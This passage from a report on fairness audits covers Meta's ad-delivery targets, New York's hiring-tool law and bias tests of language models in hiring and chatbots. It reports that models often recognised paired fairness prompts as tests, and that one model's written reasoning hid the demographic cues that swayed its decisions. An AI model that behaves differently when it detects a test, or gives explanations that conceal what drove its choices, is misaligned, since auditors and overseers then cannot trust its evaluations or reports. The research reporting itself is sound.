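| Estimated race, at most 5% | 56.8% | 64.0% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta met all eight targets. Guidehouse also checked whether errors could explain this result, which few fairness audits do. For example, some of Meta's samples of the eligible audience were too small, but the largest effect this could have had was smaller than the margin by which Meta passed. Guidehouse was less able to check the underlying data, because it worked from totals that Meta supplied and ran no test advertisements of its own.

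Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, argue that Meta could meet the targets without giving more people access to housing, partly because the measure counts impressions instead of people. If Meta showed an advertisement once each to 5,000 men and ten times each to 500 women, the variance could be zero even though ten times as many men saw it.

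The targets also count every advertisement equally, however many impressions it has. Suppose 92 advertisements have 2,000 impressions each and eight have a million each. Meta could pass the 10% target for sex by correcting only the 92 small ones, leaving 98% of all impressions uncorrected. Finally, Meta could reduce the variance by showing an advertisement to fewer people in the favoured group without showing it to more people in the other.

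Imana and colleagues tested the real system by running pairs of identical advertisements, one with the correction and one without. The correction reduced variance but raised the advertiser's cost per person reached. An alternative that split the advertiser's budget between groups reached more people in every group at a lower cost. The settlement therefore didn't require the extra cost, which came from Meta's design.

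The agreement gave the government limited means of enforcement. If Meta missed a target, it had to explain why and how it would fix the problem, and formal dispute resolution could begin only after two consecutive failures. Court oversight was due to last until 27 June 2026. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc* listed no early termination as of November 2025. Unless the parties extended the agreement, it has now expired, and the settlement no longer requires Meta to meet the targets or report on them.

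### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 requires employers to have certain automated hiring and promotion tools audited every year. The city has enforced it since July 2023. The audit covers categories of sex, race or ethnicity, and their combinations, but not age or disability. An independent auditor divides each category's selection rate by the highest category's rate to get an "impact ratio". For a tool that produces scores, the auditor compares the share of each category that scores above the median. Auditors may leave out categories that make up less than 2% of the data.

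The law sets no minimum ratio. An employer whose tool selects women half as often as men complies by publishing that fact and notifying candidates, though it could still face a claim under discrimination law. Comparing how many men and women score above the median can also hide a disparity in who gets interviewed. Suppose 51% of men and 49% of women score above the median, for a ratio of 0.96, but the employer interviews only the top tenth, which includes 14% of men and 6% of women. The ratio for interviews is 0.43.

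In *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators looked for the required documents from 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers had not necessarily broken the law, because it applies only to tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgment. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a tool does this if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion or uses it to overrule people. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them, and an outsider can't tell an exempt employer from one that ignores the law. Almost all the published ratios were above 0.8. Most tools may perform well, or employers with bad results may have decided that the law didn't cover them.

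In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement "ineffective". The city's consumer and worker protection agency had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, but the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations when they reviewed the same companies. They also made test calls to the city's complaint line, and 75% never reached the agency. The low number of complaints was therefore poor evidence that employers were complying. The 32 companies were also an unusually favourable sample, since all had published an audit.

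Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the agency accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised better handling of complaints, technical help with reviewing audits, and demonstrations of the tools. It declined to study why it received so few complaints, to look for violations that no one had reported, or to fully investigate the possible violations the Comptroller had found. Those refusals matter more than the promises, because rejected candidates rarely know enough about a tool to complain about it.

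DLA Piper told employers in January 2026 to expect stricter enforcement, with penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day. In August, the lawyers Cunningham and Witt (2026) still listed the Comptroller's findings among the main developments for employers to watch. The city has also passed *Local Law 25 of 2026*, which requires a study of how such tools affect employees.

### Passing the metric

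Critics say that organisations learn from audits to pass a metric instead of treating people fairly. All three cases partly support this. Amsterdam corrected the bias it measured but made outcomes worse for parents, a group it didn't measure. Meta's targets allow repeated impressions to count as wider access. In New York, an employer can avoid an embarrassing ratio by slightly reducing the formal weight it gives a tool in its decisions.

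The usual reply is that nobody could have made these criticisms without the numbers. Amsterdam's officials stopped a model they had believed in because a live test contradicted their earlier results. Imana and colleagues could identify the weaknesses in Meta's targets because the targets were public. The Comptroller could recheck 32 companies because the companies had published their audits.

The reply justifies measuring, but not treating a pass as sufficient. Better rules would make it harder to pass a metric without helping anyone. A regulator could count people reached instead of ad impressions, set a minimum level of access as well as a maximum gap between groups, and let outsiders run tests without telling the company in advance. New York could require employers that consider themselves exempt to say so publicly and explain why.

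Abandoning a model doesn't remove the need to measure bias. When Amsterdam dropped Smart Check, it returned to caseworkers, whose decisions its own tests had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, called this a decision in its own right. The city promised a report on caseworker bias but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

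## Fairness requirements for language models

An employer that sorts job applications with a general-purpose language model, such as GPT or Claude, has a harder task than the lender. A large language model (LLM) is a program that developers train to predict text and then adjust to follow written instructions, called prompts. The lender's credit model turns a fixed set of columns into one score, which the lender can later compare with repayment. A language model accepts any text and can produce a score, a ranking, a letter or medical advice, so it has no single target variable to check. Because the employer did not train the model, it usually can't reweight the training data or add a fairness penalty. It can only choose the model, write the prompt and decide what to do with the output.

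### One use and the whole model

Anthis, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs*, argue that no general-purpose model can be fair across all its uses. Models can't be made fair by hiding sensitive attributes from them, because free text is full of personal information. If a story explains that Alice found a trip to South America easy because she grew up in Portugal, deleting Portugal leaves the story without its explanation. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites a study of nine models in which résumés still revealed demographic identity after they were de-identified.

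Group criteria are no easier to apply, because they compare rates within a population, such as the lender's 2,000 applicants, and a general-purpose model has no such population. Requirements also conflict between tasks. A lender should ignore an applicant's sex, but a doctor may need to know a patient's, so removing this information for lending makes the model worse for medicine. A system that combines two fair components may still be unfair.

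Anthis and colleagues acknowledge that their argument isn't a mathematical proof and that someone may invent a framework that avoids these problems. Their argument is a good reason to distrust the statement "this model is fair", but it doesn't rule out testing a model for one use at a time, which they recommend. The table shows what an employer could specify.

| Part | Ranking job applications | The model as a whole |
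|---|---|---|
| Decision | Who gets an interview, after any change by a recruiter | No fixed decision |
| People affected | Applicants for this employer's jobs | Users, people they write about, authors of the training text |
| Target variable | Whether the applicant meets the job's written criteria, as judged by reviewers who don't see names | None that covers every task |
| Groups | Those the law protects where the employer hires | Vary by country and task |
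| Criterion | Changing only a cue to group membership doesn't change the decision; qualified applicants from each group get interviews equally often | Some tasks require equal treatment and others don't |
| Tolerance | One percentage point for the first comparison, five for the second | No common unit |
| Evidence | 10,000 pairs of applications run through the employer's own prompt, and results for real applicants | Benchmarks that sample a few uses |
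| Timing | Before release, and after any change to the model or prompt | Before each release |
| Owner | The head of recruitment, who can suspend the system | The developer, who doesn't control how customers use it |

The target variable is the weakest part, because the employer sees job performance only for the people it hires and has to rely on reviewers' judgment for the rest. The employer can't transfer the owner's role to the developer, because employers remain liable for discriminatory decisions that an AI system makes or heavily influences, according to PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026). The court in *Mobley v. Workday* may decide whether the vendor is liable too.

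### Changing one cue at a time

In a paired test, the tester makes two copies of an application, changes only the name or another cue in one, and checks whether the model's decision changes. Economists developed the method to test human employers. In a 2004 experiment in Boston and Chicago, fictitious applicants with distinctively White names received 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names.

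Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran a similar experiment on 14 language models. They wrote four pairs of applicants for each of about 6,000 real US job postings, 24,024 pairs in all, and asked each model to answer yes or no on whether each applicant should get a phone interview. Only pairs in which the two applicants got different answers affect the gap. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, advanced only the applicant with the White name in 953 pairs and only the one with the Black name in 443, so the gap was (953 − 443)/24,024, or 2.1 percentage points. The table gives results for six of the models.

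| Model | Only the White name advanced | Only the Black name advanced | Race gap | Sex gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 953 | 443 | 2.1 points for White names | 1.9 points for men |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 1,099 | 1,183 | No clear gap | 5.8 points for women |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,460 | 2,183 | 3.0 points for Black names | 0.8 points for women |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 404 | 571 | 0.7 points for Black names | 0.4 points for women |
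| GPT-5.4-mini | 871 | 904 | No clear gap | No clear gap |
| GLM-5.1 | 511 | 895 | 1.6 points for Black names | 0.7 points for women |

None of the 13 newer models clearly favoured White names. Seven favoured Black names, even after correcting for the number of models tested. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' later training first reversed the old bias and then, in some models, removed it. They consider a gap in either direction unfair.

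An applicant could lose an interview because of their name even when the gap between groups is zero. GPT-5.4-mini gave different answers in 1,775 pairs, or 7.4%, compared with 5.8% for GPT-3.5-turbo, but its differences favored each group about equally often. Some of these differences may be random, since a model can answer the same request differently. The tester should repeat identical requests to measure this variation, and the requirement should limit how often decisions change as well as the gap between groups.

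Paired tests also need less data than comparisons between separate groups. If changing the name changes the decision in 6% of pairs, the standard error of the gap in approval rates with n pairs is about √(0.06/n), so 2,300 pairs give a 95% confidence interval of ±1 percentage point. With two separate groups and a 50% approval rate, the same precision would require about 19,000 people per group. The employer can create the pairs instead of waiting for people to apply.

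The four-fifths rule is a poor guide to these results. Only Claude 3 Haiku would fail it, with interview rates of about 22% for men and 28% for women, a ratio of 0.79. But the applications in each pair are otherwise identical, so a much smaller gap can be evidence of disparate treatment.

To detect disparate impact, an employer has to compare results for real applicants. Suppose a model marks down every applicant who has taken two years out of work, and more women than men have done so. The model would pass the paired test, because both copies of each application contain the same career break, but it would still reject more women. PYMNTS reports on a Stanford study of more than four million applications to 150 employers that used a leading hiring platform. If the platform had recommended every racial group at the same rate, about 40,000 more applications from qualified Black and Asian candidates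 would have advanced. A test that changed only names could have missed this disparity, whatever technology the platform uses.

### How the test affects the result

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested five newer models, three commercial (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra) and two with downloadable weights (Qwen3.5 and Kimi K3). The models judged job applications, credit applications and emergency patients by rating them, answering yes or no, and ranking them four at a time. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups showed a reliable difference. In hiring, the share of yes answers was 0.2 percentage points lower for Black names than for White names, with an interval from 0.5 points lower to 0.2 points higher. Vohra and Ravikiran also checked their method by planting artificial disparities, and found that it reliably detected the large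 ones but not the smallest.

The order in which candidates were listed affected their ranking at least as much as race did. The first candidate listed gained 0.11 places in the ranking on average, about twice the largest effect of a name, though chance could explain the difference between the two effects. An employer that asks a model to rank applicants should therefore shuffle the list and repeat the ranking.

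The models also often identified the request as a test. When four applications were identical except for the names, the models always ranked them equally. When asked what the request was for, they described it as a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. This fell to 2% when the applications also differed in quality. A test that compares otherwise identical applications side by side may therefore reveal little about ordinary use.

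These results are based on only 12 basic profiles for each kind of decision, taken from *AgentFairBench* (2026). The paper warns that names are a coarse signal of race because they also suggest social class. Its experts agreed with the intended decision for 92% of the credit profiles but only 67% of the emergency ones, where a clinician objected that hospitals assign priorities instead of rejecting patients.

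A model can favour different groups in different tasks. In Gao and colleagues' test, GPT-4o-mini offered interviews to women 1.9 percentage points more often than to men. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) asked the same model and four other older ones to estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés. GPT-4o-mini's estimates averaged $899 higher for the male versions, and all five models favoured men, by 1.0% to 2.8%.

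The male résumés used words such as "decisive" and the female résumés used words such as "empathetic", so they differed in more than names. When Keita and colleagues used the same descriptions for both, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models told to act as an ordinary recruiter. When the models were told to act as a senior expert, the estimate rose in only one of the four. An employer that uses a model for both interviews and pay needs to test each decision with the prompt it will use.

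### When realistic details bring bias back

Telling a model not to discriminate may not prevent bias in realistic settings. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that such instructions nearly eliminated bias in simple tests. They then kept the instructions and added an employer's name, location and description of its culture, taken from public careers pages. With Meta's details, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended interviews for Black candidates 6 to 9 percentage points more often than for White ones. The gap in Mistral Small, a model with downloadable weights, rose from 2 to 11 points.

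In Karvonen and Marks's experiments, gaps in interview rates reached 12 percentage points and always favoured Black and female candidates. Asking the commercial models to explain their reasoning before deciding removed the gap, but it returned when the prompt told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Karvonen and Marks suspected that Meta's statements about diversity were responsible, but the gap remained when they deleted those statements.

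The models' explanations didn't reveal the bias. In 63 cases, Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or sex, but its written reasoning mentioned neither. Removing names didn't eliminate the bias, because some models favoured candidates whose résumés mentioned a historically Black college.

Karvonen and Marks had more success changing the models' internal numerical representations. They averaged the representations of texts about each group and used the difference to find a direction u associated with race or sex. If v is the representation of a new application and b is the midpoint between the two groups along u, the correction is

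v′ = v − (v · u − b)u

where v · u measures how far the application lies along that direction. If the groups average 6 and 2, the midpoint is 4, so an application at 5.5 moves back by 1.5. Every application ends up at the midpoint, and the rest of its representation stays the same. The correction kept the gaps below 2.5 points, and scores on a general knowledge test fell by between 0.1 and 3.7 points. It requires access to the model's internals, which an employer that rents a commercial model doesn't have.

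The tests omitted detailed job descriptions, which can also affect how models treat candidates. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) found that some models favoured non-White candidates when a job advertisement used inclusive language, while others disadvantaged them when the advertisement stressed cultural fit. The employer should therefore include its real advertisements in its test.

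### Dialect

A person's way of writing can reveal their background even without a name. In *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) compared how language models judge writers of African American English and standard American English. They adapted a linguistics experiment in which listeners judge speakers of different languages or dialects from recordings. They gave 12 versions of five models, up to GPT-4, thousands of social media posts, many in pairs with the same meaning, such as "they be feelin too real" and "they feel too real". They then had the models complete sentences about the writer, without mentioning the writer's race in the prompt.

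The models associated African American English with less prestigious jobs. In hypothetical trials where the defendant's post was the only evidence, they convicted 68.7% of defendants who used African American English and 62.1% of those who used standard English. When defendants were described as guilty of murder, the models sentenced 27.7% of those who used African American English to death, compared with 22.8% of those who used standard English.

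The bias against speakers of African American English was hard to notice because direct questions about race produced very different answers. GPT-4 associated African Americans with words such as "brilliant" and "intelligent", but associated speakers of the dialect with "suspicious" and "aggressive". Training with human feedback had improved the answers to direct questions but had no clear effect on the hidden associations.

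These models are now old, and evidence on newer ones is more limited. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) reports that after a passage in African American English, all six models tested still assigned a higher probability to a continuation in standard English. On multiple-choice questions, however, one of them, Gemma-3, picked the matching dialect 63.4% of the time. A preference for standard English is a reason to test whether a model would reject a job applicant over dialect, but it doesn't show that the model would. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) suggests two causes of the preference: the dialect is rare in training text, and the programs that grade answers during training often give it lower scores.

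Dialect bias matters most when a model assesses free-text answers or interview transcripts, because formal résumés may contain little dialect. An employer can test for it by rewriting an answer in another dialect without changing its meaning, then comparing the model's assessments. If they differ, the employer has to decide whether the job requires standard English, which an editor's job might but a warehouse job probably doesn't.

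### Fairness to the person using a chatbot

In hiring, an employer uses the model to evaluate applicants. A chatbot can also treat its own users unequally, for example by suggesting nursing to Mary and medicine to John when both ask for career advice. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel et al., 2024) describes how OpenAI measures this using real ChatGPT conversations.

ChatGPT can store a user's name, so the researchers replayed the first message of a conversation with different names. They could not replay whole conversations, because a different first answer would have led the user to write something else. A second language model judged whether the difference between two answers reinforced a harmful stereotype. Some differences arise by chance, so the researchers subtracted the percentage of pairs that reversed the stereotype from the percentage that matched it. If 1.4%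 of pairs matched the stereotype and 0.9% reversed it, the net rate would be 0.5%.

Across random English messages, the rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1%, but it was higher for some tasks. When users asked for a story, the rate for GPT-3.5-turbo was above 2%, while the newer models stayed below 1% on every task. The quality of answers did not differ significantly by sex or race. Biases in four finished models were roughly 3 to 12 times smaller than in earlier versions that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning, a later stage of training.

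The method reflects ordinary use better than invented questions do, but the 66 tasks it distinguishes cover only about a third of messages. The second model's judgments agreed well with people's on gender and less well on race. Changing the name can't reveal bias against someone's writing style. Because the conversations are private, outsiders can't reproduce the results.

### When groups should be treated differently

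Paired tests flag any change in the answer, but sometimes the correct answer depends on the group. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a US shop that bans staff from wearing anything on their heads. The shop may forbid a baseball cap, but the law generally requires it to accommodate a hijab. Anthis and colleagues note that sex and pregnancy can be essential to a medical decision. A model that ignored them could pass a test that required identical answers and still endanger a patient.

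Wang and colleagues found that 32 of 37 earlier fairness benchmarks could be passed by a model that ignored group differences. They wrote eight new ones with 2,000 multiple-choice questions each. In half of the questions, the right answer distinguishes between groups, and in the other half it treats them alike. Difference awareness is the share of the first half that a model answers correctly. Contextual awareness is the share of the model's distinctions that are correct:

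correct distinctions / (correct distinctions + distinctions where none was warranted)

A model that answers 700 of the first 1,000 questions correctly has a difference awareness of 0.70. If it also draws a distinction in 300 of the other 1,000, its contextual awareness is 700/(700 + 300), which is also 0.70.

The researchers tested ten models in late 2024. GPT-4o and Gemma-2 9b scored at least 0.95 on older fairness tests but rarely above 0.75 on the new ones. Telling a model to avoid bias usually lowered its difference awareness. A model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation could switch to saying that neither sex was. Prompts that encouraged distinctions led models to make them even where they shouldn't.

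Half of the benchmarks are about facts and half are about values. In one of the values benchmarks, models are asked whether more effort should be made to recruit an underrepresented group into an occupation, and people who oppose affirmative action would reject the answer marked as correct. Wang and colleagues therefore let users choose which benchmarks to apply and advise against averaging their scores.

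An employer might use the same model to rank job applicants and to answer managers' questions about dress codes. The model should treat a Muslim and a Christian applicant alike in the ranking, but it may have to distinguish between them when explaining the law. The employer therefore needs a separate requirement for each use, and the requirement for answering questions should list the differences that it permits or requires.

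### What developers publish

Developers usually describe their tests of a new model in a document called a system card. Recent cards from Anthropic, which makes Claude, list three tests of bias and integrity: political even-handedness, election integrity, and the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ). The *Claude Fable 5* system card reports that the model performs similarly to its predecessors in this area.

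BBQ checks whether a model relies on stereotypes when a story leaves out information. In one question, a man with a new briefcase and a man in a wheelchair enter a lawyer's office, and the model must say who could not understand the discussion. The right answer is that there isn't enough information. The even-handedness test compares how a model handles opposing political views. eWeek's *Anthropic: How to Spot AI Bias* gives Anthropic's results on this test for some older models, including 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4.

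These tests can detect some harms, but they don't measure whether a model treats equally qualified job applicants or borrowers alike. BBQ has also become too easy. *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (Guey, Bougault and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of ten bias tests on ten models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2. On BBQ, the models nearly always gave the neutral answer, so differences between models accounted for only 0.5% of the variation in scores. Eight of the other tests still found gender bias. When a related test forced the models to choose between equal candidates of different social classes, they picked the working-class candidate 273 times out of 278.

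The tests disagreed about which models were most biased. Their agreement was 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, no better than chance, although a comparison of so few models could miss weak agreement. An employer therefore can't rely on one test's ranking to choose the fairest model. Even within one test, a single bias score can hide differences between groups. In *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (2026), DeepSeek's responses changed about twice as much with a person's religious appearance as with their race.

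A developer can't test every use its customers invent, but it could publish paired tests for a few common and serious uses, such as hiring and lending, and release the code. Employers would then have to repeat the tests with their own prompts and job advertisements, because adding a company's name and culture changed the result in Karvonen and Marks's experiments.
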